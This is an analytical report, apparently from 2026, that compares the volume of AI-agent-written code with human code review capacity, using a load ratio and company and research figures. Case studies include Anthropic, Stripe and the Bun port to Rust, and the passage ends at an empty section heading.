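# AI Output and Human Review Capacity: Measuring the Gap, 2023 to 2026

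## Code review, AI agents and how output is compared with review time

In code review, programmers check one another's changes before they enter a shared body of code, called the codebase. The practice grew out of formal inspection meetings in which each participant had a set role. Most teams now do it less formally, through the same software that stores their code. AI systems have begun to write a large share of the changes that reviewers see. Whether reviewers can keep up is partly a matter of counting, which requires a few terms and one ratio.

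### The life of a change

Most of the terms come from GitHub, a platform for hosting code. To change a program, a programmer first makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched. The programmer then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Automated checks run tests on the proposal. Colleagues read and comment on the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and the author revises. If the team is satisfied, someone merges the pull request into the codebase; otherwise someone closes it. Merged code can be a small part of what an AI system generated, since developers throw out drafts that no colleague sees.

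GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three verdicts a reviewer can give: comment, approve or request changes. A reviewer can approve without writing a comment, and the record of that approval looks much the same whether the reviewer spent forty minutes on the code or four seconds. Administrators can require an approval before anyone merges, but projects differ on whether they do.

Catching mistakes is only one purpose of code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, spreading knowledge through a team, knowing what colleagues are doing, and sharing ownership of the result. An automated checker that finds bugs may do little for these other purposes.

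### From suggested lines to whole changes

In 2023, programmers used AI for small pieces of code. Coding assistants completed a line or a function as the programmer typed, and people also asked chatbots for short snippets and copied them into a text editor. *When AI builds itself*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, describes this copying from chatbots as the way people worked at the company from 2023 to 2025.

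A coding agent takes an instruction, works through many steps, edits several files, runs the tests and submits the result for review. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the main coding agents arrived within about half a year: Devin in November 2024, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in January 2025 (Copilot's date is unofficial), Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in May. Agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents, and a developer can have one agent fix a bug while another builds a feature. By GitHub's own count, reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September.

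For reviewers, the important change is when a person first reads the code. A programmer who accepts a suggested line has normally looked at it, so writing and checking happen together. An agent can hand over several hundred finished lines, with tests and a tidy description, that nobody has read. A person may first read them at the pull request or later, if at all.

AI companies also measure output in tokens, the units in which language models read and write. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that one token is about four characters of English and that 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. But some models also generate reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output even though they never appear in the visible answer. A million output tokens may therefore contain far fewer than 750,000 words to review.

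### Why the evidence comes mostly from code

Software teams routinely log, date and attribute their changes, while memos, research notes and slide decks rarely leave comparable records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 28 months of work at one mid-sized company from 196,212 pull requests, each with an author, timestamps, size, labels, comments and reviews. Public code allows the same on a larger scale. The AIDev dataset, which *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) draws on, holds more than 456,000 agent-written pull requests from over 61,000 code repositories up to August 2025.

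Attribution is the weakest of the three. Researchers identify agents' work by the traces it leaves. The search signals in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) include branch names that begin with "codex/" or "claude/", labels, author accounts and the e-mail addresses on commits (saved sets of changes). Copilot and Devin work through their own bot accounts. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request appears under the name of the developer who started the agent, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out. If that developer renames the branch and removes the other traces, the change looks like human work, so counts based on these traces will tend to miss some of what agents wrote.

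### Review capacity and the load ratio

Two formulas put output and checking on the same scale.

**Review capacity** = number of reviewers × hours each has for review × amount each can check per hour, at a stated standard

**Load ratio** = hours needed to review the output at that standard ÷ hours people have for review

In an invented example, the five people on a team each have five hours a week for review, or 25 hours in total. They merge 50 changes a week of 100 lines each, and they read 200 lines an hour when they read properly. The week's 5,000 lines take 25 hours to review, so the load ratio is 1 and the team reads everything.

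Now the team adopts agents and its output triples to 150 changes a week. Reviewing them to the old standard would take 75 hours, but the team still has 25 hours for review, so the load ratio is 3.

The load depends on the number of changes multiplied by their size, so a count of pull requests alone can miss much of it. Twice as many changes, each 50% longer, would also bring the invented team to 3. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026.

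The "stated standard" has to stay the same from year to year. If the overloaded reviewers start to skim at 600 lines an hour, using that speed in the formula brings the load ratio back to 1, and the measure no longer shows the overload. Real reviewers' hours and speeds are much harder to establish than the invented team's, and a later section deals with them.

A ratio above 1 suggests pressure on reviewers but does not by itself prove neglect. The ratio is based on the assumption that every change deserves human review to the same standard, and a team may reasonably decide that a routine update to an outside library does not. AI review affects the ratio only if it changes human review capacity. Capacity rises when an AI reviewer's comments help a person read faster with the same care. If the AI replaces the person, human capacity does not change and the code gets no human review.

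The closest published terms for comparing output with review time come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to find out how programmers think agents affect review. It describes a rising review load that strains the review budget, the time available for reviewing. The paper offers this as a theory for others to test, based on what people say about their work, and some of those accounts come from vendors.

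### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. He was discussing computers with many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to teams. Suppose writing takes 80% of the working time behind a change and review takes 20%. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job gets about 3.6 times faster, since 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80/10) ≈ 3.6, and review then takes up about 71% of the working time. Even instant writing would make the job only five times faster, because the review time would remain.

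Anthropic says that human review became a new bottleneck as the company pushed more code through. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include review hours.

The law assumes that the slow step stays constant, but a team under pressure can rush review or skip it. Skipping review removes both the bottleneck and the checking.

### What gives when the ratio passes 1

A team cannot go on doing 75 hours of review in 25. Something has to change, and each possibility leaves a different trace.

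| What gives | The invented team at a ratio of 3 | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| The queue grows | 100 more changes wait each week; after four weeks the backlog is eight weeks' work | Longer times from opening to merging |
| Review gets thinner | Reviewers skim at 600 lines an hour | More silent approvals, fewer comments |
| Reviewers skip changes | 100 changes a week merge unread | A smaller share of changes with any human review |
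| The team holds output back | Authors submit only 50 changes a week | Flat pull-request counts |
| The team adds reviewers or makes them faster | 75 review hours a week, or 600 lines an hour with the old care | More reviewers, or quicker reviews with no loss of quality |

Less thorough review and faster review that is just as thorough have the same reading speed in this table. Telling them apart requires knowing whether reviewers still catch the problems they used to catch, which a pull-request log does not record.

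A longer review queue is the least harmful outcome for oversight, because the checking still gets done. Faros AI studied over 10,000 developers in 2025 and found that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. These figures come second-hand from *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), and Faros AI has a commercial interest because it sells software for measuring engineering teams. Review time can also include both waiting and reading, so part of the rise could be more careful reviewing.

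Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who answered the relevant question, 47% said that since AI-assisted writing began they more often fall short of the thorough review they wanted to give, while 19% said less often. Agarwal and colleagues suggest two reasons, which are that people look less closely when they have more to read and that sustained load also wears down their willingness to do the job well. AI code that looks clean and idiomatic adds to the problem because it makes reviewers less wary.

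Counting pull requests with no recorded review can overstate how often people skip review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests in a sample from popular repositories, but these may include some that a developer read and merged without comment. Agarwal and colleagues report that the rate of independent review for agents' pull requests is above the human rate if the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer, and below it if that developer counts as the author. Some teams also skip human review as a matter of policy. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code, while the Debian project requires human review of every pull request.

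Limits on output are most visible in open source, where strangers can submit work and a few maintainers have to handle it. GitHub now lets a project cap how many pull requests an outside user can have open at once, or accept them only from collaborators, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026).

Adding reviewers would be the obvious remedy, but there is little early evidence that teams are doing so. Raida and Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that a single developer read, fixed and merged the code in 79% of them. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), Raida observes that most agent pull requests still had one reviewer even in the busiest small projects. Existing reviewers can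 instead spend less time coding to free up hours for review, but Agarwal and colleagues expect this to reduce motivation.

AI has a mixed record so far in making reviewers faster. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% of developers who had used AI for review said it sped up their reviewing. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than developers who had not used it. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, or AI may not help them keep up, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

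A team may also do several of these things at once, as He and colleagues' company did when review demand exceeded its capacity. The following sections examine which of them happened between 2023 and 2026, and how far the records can show it.

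## What "AI-written code" means and what companies report

The load ratio is calculated from an amount of code, but AI companies more often publish AI's percentage share of their new code. Google reported 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic reported over 80% a month later. News reports tend to compare such figures, although the companies do not all count the same thing. A percentage also does not show how much code reviewers have to read.

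### Four ways to count

Two invented cases help compare the counting rules. In the first, an AI system drafts 100 lines and a programmer rewrites 50 of them before merging. In the second, an agent copies an 1,800-line file from an open-source library (ready-made code that anyone may reuse) into a project, and a programmer writes 200 lines by hand the same day.

One rule suits assistants that complete code as the programmer types. The editor logs each suggestion the programmer accepts, and the company divides the accepted characters by the total of accepted and typed characters. For the rewritten draft, the programmer accepts 100 lines and types 50, so the AI share is about 67%, although AI wrote only half of what the team merged. The share is too high because it includes accepted text that the programmer soon deleted. The rule can also give too low a share, because programmers paste in code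 from chatbots, and a company may count pasted text as typed or leave it out. Agents fit the rule badly because they edit files directly and nobody accepts a suggestion. On a strict reading, the copied library file adds nothing and that day's AI share is zero.

Google's Smart Paste feature uses AI to adjust pasted code to fit the file around it. It accounts for more than 1% of the company's new code, according to HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese summary of a paper by Google engineers. Whether to credit a line it has adjusted to the AI, the programmer or whoever wrote the original is a matter of convention.

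Anthropic's figure of over 80% for May 2026 is the share of lines merged to production, the code in live use, that it can attribute to Claude. It excludes drafts that developers throw away, so it comes closer to what reviewers face. The result still depends on how a company traces a line to its author. For the rewritten draft, tracing each line gives an AI share of 50%, while crediting the whole change to the tool that produced it gives 100%. The copied library file distorts the count more, because an agent submitted 1,800 of the day's 2,000 lines, making the AI share 90%, but AI wrote none of them. A reviewer could check the file quickly by comparing it with the original.

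Anthropic says in a footnote that its figure is conservative for two reasons. Its attribution process misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code, which no person wrote by hand. People therefore typed less than the remaining fifth. The footnote does not cover lines that Claude drafted and an engineer changed, or files that Claude copied. According to the footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher number, 90% or more, because they included scripts and experimental code.

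Researchers outside a company cannot trace lines through its internal systems, so they often count labeled changes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, collected the commits that 182 open-source projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They attributed a commit to an agent if the author name, e-mail address or signature matched a known agent, such as a closing line that names Claude as co-author. Under this rule, the rewritten draft counts entirely as an AI change, or entirely as a human change if the programmer commits it without the signature. The day of the copied file has one AI change and one human change, so the AI share is 50%. This method counts a corrected typo the same as an 1,800-line file.

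Xia and Miller chose projects in which agents were regularly active, but commits with an AI label averaged only about 170 of 2,270 per project, or 7%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of changes carry an AI label. Open-source projects may use agents less, or their contributors may leave fewer labels, and a count of labels cannot distinguish between these explanations. GitHub's figure of over 40% for September 2026 instead measures the share of pull requests that an agent started, some of which a person may have rewritten before the merge.

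Surveys measure AI-written code most loosely, because they ask people to estimate. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's next report puts the average at 65%, according to NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers' Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds*. A survey by CloudBees, which also sells developer tools, put the share of the codebase "generated or assisted" by AI at 61%, according to the evidence review in *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). A function that a person wrote and an AI system corrected could count as assisted, so these percentages should be higher than a count of AI-written lines from the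 same teams.

### An independent estimate from public code

Outsiders cannot check company figures that come from internal logs. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated the AI share from the code itself. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to tell human-written functions from AI-written ones in the programming language Python. A function is a named block of code that does one task.

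The researchers gathered about 4,000 functions written by humans. Some came from GitHub code of 2018, before capable code generators existed. Others came from later collections of programming problems, which reduced the risk that the classifier would mistake newer human habits for AI. One language model then described each human function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description, so the two functions in each pair did much the same job and differed mainly in who wrote them. On functions held back from training, the classifier scored 0.964, which means it rated a random AI function as more likely to be AI than a random human one about 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

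Daniotti and colleagues then ran the classifier on 31 million functions from 80 million commits. For the United States, they used all the Python commits they could collect from GitHub users who gave a US location. For five other countries, they used samples of 2,000 programmers. They counted a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. They estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions from US contributors. The share was between 21% and 25% in Germany, France and India, about 15% in Russia and about 12% in China.

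These figures are not simply the share of functions that the classifier flagged. A classifier flags some human code by mistake and overlooks some AI code, so the researchers corrected for both errors:

**AI share** = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 95% of AI-written functions and 8% of human-written ones. If it flags 34% of the functions in a sample, the AI-written share is (0.34 − 0.08) ÷ (0.95 − 0.08), or about 30%.

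The correction depends on error rates the researchers measured on their own examples, and their AI examples came from only three OpenAI models. Code that people generate with other models, or edit afterwards, may be harder to detect. If the detection rate in the invented case were 80% and 34% of code were still flagged, the AI share would be 36%. False alarms seem to be less of a problem, because the corrected US share was about zero in 2020, when there was little AI code.

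The classifier labels each function as a whole, so it could label the programmer's rewritten draft as either AI-written or human-written. If the programmer commits the AI draft first and rewrites half of it later, the rewrite falls below the 80% threshold and only the AI draft counts. The classifier should handle the copied library file better than the other rules do, because people wrote those functions and the code should look human-written.

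The estimate covers only functions in public Python code. Daniotti and colleagues call it remarkably similar to the shares that Microsoft and Google claim. The similarity gives some support for the rough level at the time, but it cannot validate the company figures, because the companies measured private code in many languages and by their own rules.

### What the companies have reported

Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2024 AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Pichai later put the share at over 30%, and in April 2026 he said it had risen from 50% the previous autumn to 75%. Microsoft's figure comes from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and covers only some projects.

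Anthropic's newest figure comes from the prospectus for its planned public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. In it, the company states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The latest figure from any company comes from Yandex, a Russian technology firm, which told the news agency TASS that AI helped create 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

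| Date | Company | AI share | What the company counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted | Koren and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | EconoTimes; Michels and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in some projects | Michels and colleagues |
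| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | "70, 80, 90 percent" | Unspecified; a remark by chief executive Dario Amodei | Koren and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | Business Standard |
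| November 2026 | Yandex | 90% | New lines created with AI's help | Sostav |

Only Anthropic's merged-line figures come with a published counting method. Google reports a share of "new code" without saying whether it counts characters, lines or changes. If Google changed its method as its engineers moved from suggestions to agents, part of the rise from 25% to 75% would come from the new method. HeadTopics describes Google's share as code that AI wrote or drafted. Under that description, an AI draft that engineers later rewrote would count in full, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence of Google's actual rule.

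In October 2026 Pichai called the share of code written by AI "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer of them, as Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports. Mint cautions that a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this is due to AI. For estimating review load, though, the 30% increase in changes is more useful than an AI share of 75%.

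Anthropic's entries do not form a single series either, because the company counted merged lines in May and "contributions" in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, which it calculates from internal data. It has a commercial interest in a high number because it sells the coding agent that produces the code.

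The starting point of Anthropic's series is doubtful too. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI wrote about 30% of Python functions from US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024, when Anthropic's figure for its own code was still in the low single digits. Its engineers are unlikely to have used AI that much less than other programmers. They more likely copied code from chatbots, as the company says was common then, and Anthropic couldn't identify the pasted code as AI-written. If so, part of the rise to 80% comes from Anthropic starting to count code that AI was already writing.

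Numbers can also change as people repeat them. Nadella gave a figure of 20–30% for some projects, but Xia and Miller, in their introduction, give it as close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase. A codebase includes all the code a company has accumulated over decades, and new code is a small part of that.

### From a share to a volume

Even a perfectly measured AI share leaves the amount of code unknown. If people go on writing as much as before and AI adds to it, the total follows from the share:

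**Total code** = human-written code ÷ (1 − AI share)

When AI writes 75% of the code, people write a quarter of it, so the total is four times what people write. If AI writes code that people would otherwise have written, the total doesn't change and people write less.

| AI share | Total code if people write as much as before | Human-written code if the total stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times the old total | 75% of the old amount |
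| 50% | 2 times | 50% |
| 75% | 4 times | 25% |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% |

The invented team from the previous section had 25 hours a week for review, enough to read 5,000 lines properly. Suppose AI now writes 75% of its code. If people still write 5,000 lines, the total rises to 20,000, which would take 100 hours to review, and the load ratio is 4. If people write half as much as before, the total doubles to 10,000 lines and the ratio is 2. If the total stays at 5,000 lines, review at the old speed still takes 25 hours and the ratio remains 1. In all three cases, the team could truthfully announce that AI writes three quarters of its code.

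When the AI-written share is high, small differences in counting imply large differences in volume. Moving from 25% to 30% raises the implied total from 1.33 to 1.43 times the human-written part, while moving from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. Anthropic's merged-line figure of 80% implies a total of 5 times the human-written part, and its leaders' estimate of 90% implies 10 times.

Evidence from 2024 suggests that AI-written code largely replaced human-written code instead of adding to it. If people had kept writing as much code as before, a 30% AI share would mean 43% more code in total. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same programmers at different levels of AI use and found that using AI for 30% of functions was associated with only 2.4% more commits per quarter. Koren and colleagues cite the same study with a figure of 3.6%, which is still small. Commits may have grown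 longer, and Daniotti and colleagues caution that their design is not optimized for identifying causes. Still, their results give little sign that AI had greatly increased the amount of public Python code by the end of 2024.

The formula would have overstated growth in public code in 2024, but it understates growth at Anthropic in 2026. Business Standard reports that, according to the filing, daily code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, while a 90% share would imply a tenfold increase. If the share were exactly 90%, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times as much code as an engineer produced in 2024, and engineers are unlikely to have typed that much. Either Claude's true share is well above 90%, the remainder includes a lot of other machine-made code, or the two figures count different things.

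### Code that no person composed

An AI share gives a rough idea of how much code no person composed, which a line count cannot. When a programmer writes a function by hand, they work out what it should do and how, and the reviewer can check that reasoning and ask about it. When an agent writes the function, the developer who gave the instruction may know the goal but not the method, so the reviewer may be the first person to understand the code. Review could therefore take longer even if the number of lines stays the same.

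The share of code written by AI includes both code that developers have reviewed and code they have not read. In 2025, as Michels and colleagues recount, the programmer Simon Willison distinguished between these two ways of using AI. A developer who reviews, tests and understands everything the AI wrote is using it as a "typing assistant". In "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined a month earlier, the developer runs the program to see whether it works and does not read the code.

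The mix of AI-written code has probably changed over time. Pichai reported his first figure in October 2024, before the main coding agents arrived, so the quarter of Google's new code that he attributed to AI probably consisted largely of suggestions and snippets that a programmer had seen while working. Google's AI share tripled over the next 18 months, but the share of code that reached review before anyone had read it may have grown much faster. The published percentages do not measure that share.

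Every week, the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests in which its internal agents, called Minions, wrote all the code, according to Michels and colleagues. They do not give Stripe's total number of pull requests, so the share written entirely by AI cannot be calculated from this figure.

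## How much code is produced, merged and kept

Estimating how much reviewers have to read requires the volume of code as well as an AI share, such as 80% or 90%. Published volumes are hard to compare because companies and researchers count code at different points between an AI system's first draft and the program on a user's computer. Some code is dropped along the way, so counts taken later are smaller.

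An AI system generates code, and an agent or a developer submits some of it as a pull request. The team merges some of the submitted code. Months later, some of the merged lines are still in the codebase, and edits have replaced the rest. Some of the code reaches users in a release, a published, packaged version of the program.

Human review happens mainly between submission and merging. A draft that never becomes a pull request takes no reviewer time, while a rejected pull request does, even though a count of merged code excludes it. Xia and Miller cite a study in which teams eventually merged more than 80% of the pull requests written with Claude Code, so counting only merged pull requests there would miss up to a fifth of the changes that reviewers received. A count of surviving code misses more, because if someone replaces a line after two months, both versions needed review but the count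 includes only the new one.

The load ratio should therefore use submitted code. Anthropic and Stripe publish merged code instead, which is the nearest substitute.

### Merged code at Anthropic and Stripe

Anthropic measures how many lines of code each engineer merges per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day as in 2024.

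Code output per engineer is a convenient measure for estimating review load because engineers both write and review code. Hiring more of them adds code and reviewers in the same proportion, so the review load per engineer doesn't change. An engineer who spent four hours a week on review in 2024 would have needed 32 hours a week by the spring of 2026 if the company still reviewed every line at the same speed and to the same standard.

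Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than without AI. The median answer was about 4 times, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Michels and colleagues list confusing output volume with productivity as one of the patterns behind the conflicting evidence on AI coding. This caveat matters less for review, because someone still has to read the lines that add little.

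Part of the increase is work nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic describes the figure inconsistently. At the start of its article, it says that engineers "ship" 8 times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the chart shows merged code and compares it with 2024. Because output was already climbing in 2025, the two baselines should not give the same multiple. The prospectus's later figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, unless the two figures measure different things.

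Stripe says it merged about 1,000 agent-written pull requests a week in the first part of its blog post *Minions*, and over 1,300 a week in the second. InfoQ (2026) reported the higher figure in March 2026. Stripe says that people review all of these pull requests.

Stripe does not say how long the changes are. If each had 61 lines, the median at the company that He and colleagues studied, they would total about 79,000 lines a week. A common guideline, whose basis a later section examines, puts careful review at 200 to 400 lines an hour. At that speed, reviewing them would take 200 to 400 hours a week, or five to ten people working full time. The real load is probably higher, because a few very long changes usually pull the average above the median. Stripe lists developer attention among its most constrained resources.

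### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had built it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has an interest in the story because Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and he was using his employer's model before its release.

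He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should be written in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. Further rounds fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then got Bun's existing tests to pass. In a typical round, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons to reject it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

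The size of the job depends on where in the funnel one measures it:

| What to count | Lines | Hours to read at 400 lines an hour | Hours to read at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents wrote, including code they later replaced | About 1,780,000 | 4,450 | 8,900 |
| Lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 5,046 |
| Rust code in Bun in July 2026 | About 780,000 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
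| The original Zig, without comments | 535,496 | 1,339 | 2,677 |

The first row is the sum of the hourly totals in Sumner's article. The figure for the merged change includes comments and blank lines, and the July figure covers only Rust, so the drop between them may partly reflect differences in what was counted.

Reading the merged change would take one person 63 to 126 weeks at 40 hours a week. It would take 10 to 19 years at five hours a week, the time each member of the invented team in the first section has for review. Finishing within the 11 days would take 29 to 57 people reading eight hours a day. Checking a translation properly also means reading the original code, which raises the total reading time to between 3,900 and 7,700 hours.

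Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That is 6,000 hours, at 2,000 working hours per engineer. Carefully reading the merged lines alone would have taken between two fifths and five sixths of that time.

Sumner did not read all of the ported code. He checked that the reviewing agents caught differences between the two versions and that the code followed the guide. He also read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, but did not say how much. He relied heavily on Bun's tests, which make over a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on both versions. He merged the port after all of them had passed on every platform.

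The port suited this approach unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, and the same agent may write both the code and its tests.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it) and says the team has fixed them all. One occurred because a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Rust removes these checks and their contents from finished builds, so the feature broke only there. The line looks almost the same in both languages, so a person comparing them could have missed the problem too. The count includes only regressions found by July. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

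It is unclear even whether this code counts as released. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Willison (2026) concluded that this version was in use on millions of devices. But as of July 19, Bun had published only test builds of it, not a regular release.

The port also shows that token counts are a poor measure of review load. The agents produced 690 million output tokens before the merge, or about 680 per merged line, while a 40-character line is about 10 tokens by OpenAI's rule of four characters to a token. The rest presumably went to code that the agents replaced, their reviews of one another, and other text that no person had to approve.

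Another case of this size is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to it in a few weeks, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the AI-written code at that volume. Reading that much at the guideline speed would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours.

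### Commits across GitHub

GitHub's totals cover far more software than any single company's, but they mostly count commits. Its annual report, *Octoverse*, counted nearly 1 billion commits in 2025, 25.1% more than in 2024. In early April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that developers and agents were making 275 million commits a week, and projected 14 billion for the year if the rate stayed the same. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes his post.

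Reviewers usually see a pull request, which can collect many commits. Bun's port took 6,778 commits and ended in one merged change. Other activity on GitHub has grown much less than 14-fold. Daigle also reported that weekly computing time on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tests and similar jobs, rose from 1 billion minutes in 2025 to 2.1 billion in a week that was not yet over. If every new commit had set off the usual tests, the minutes should have risen about as fast as the commits, so many of the new commits may be small steps by agents or belong to projects with few tests.

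Merged pull requests on GitHub rose by 23% in 2025, about as fast as commits. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* covers only uploads and pull requests that cross national borders into public projects. These grew by 16% in one quarter.

Commits that carry an AI label have grown fastest. A search reported in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million in public projects in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier (about 830,000). Claude Code accounts for 87% of the labeled commits, but that may be largely because it labels its commits more often than other tools do. Xia and Miller cite more than 5 million weekly users for OpenAI's Codex in June 2026 and a similar estimate for Claude Code. If the two tools have similar numbers of users, Codex probably labels far fewer of its commits.

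The labeled commits come to about 3.8 million a week, or 1.4% of the weekly total that Daigle gave in April. GitHub says that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September. Both percentages can be true because the first is the share of all commits that are public and labeled, while the second is a share of pull requests.

AI's share of lines of code is also larger than its share of commits. An earlier version of *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that commits with an agent as author or co-author are larger than those by people alone. The later version, a study of 128,018 projects, estimates that 22% to 29% of GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents on February 21, 2026.

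### What remains after merging

Xia and Miller tracked whether later commits changed or removed the lines that agents and people added over a year to the 182 open-source projects they studied. At the end of the year, 75.8% of the agents' lines and 65.6% of the human lines were untouched.

This comparison favors the agents because their lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. Xia and Miller estimated how fast lines of the same age changed, adjusting for project and file type. By that measure, agents' lines changed 11% faster than human ones, but the plausible range ran from 15% slower to 45% faster, so the study found no clear difference. Results varied widely between projects.

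The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines were corrected, mostly to fix bugs, at a rate 49% higher than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Both shares are small, and some of the "human" code may have come from AI tools that left no label, which would make the true gap larger.

The extra corrections give reviewers more changes to check. Agents made nearly half of the later changes to lines that agents had written, so some of the code an agent adds this month leads to more agent-written changes in later months.

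Code may survive only because nobody has looked at it, so survival does not show that it is good. Liu and colleagues tracked problems instead of lines by running automated checkers on 302,600 commits with AI labels, and found that the commits had introduced 484,366 problems. Of the problems they could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. About nine in ten of all the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but do not usually make it fail.

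Xia and Miller also compared projects by how often they merged pull requests without review. In projects where the share of unreviewed merges was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human lines. This fits the idea that review catches problems early, though projects that often skip review may have other habits that explain it. The project characteristics Xia and Miller tested, including this one, together accounted for only 6% of the variation between projects.

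### From code to releases

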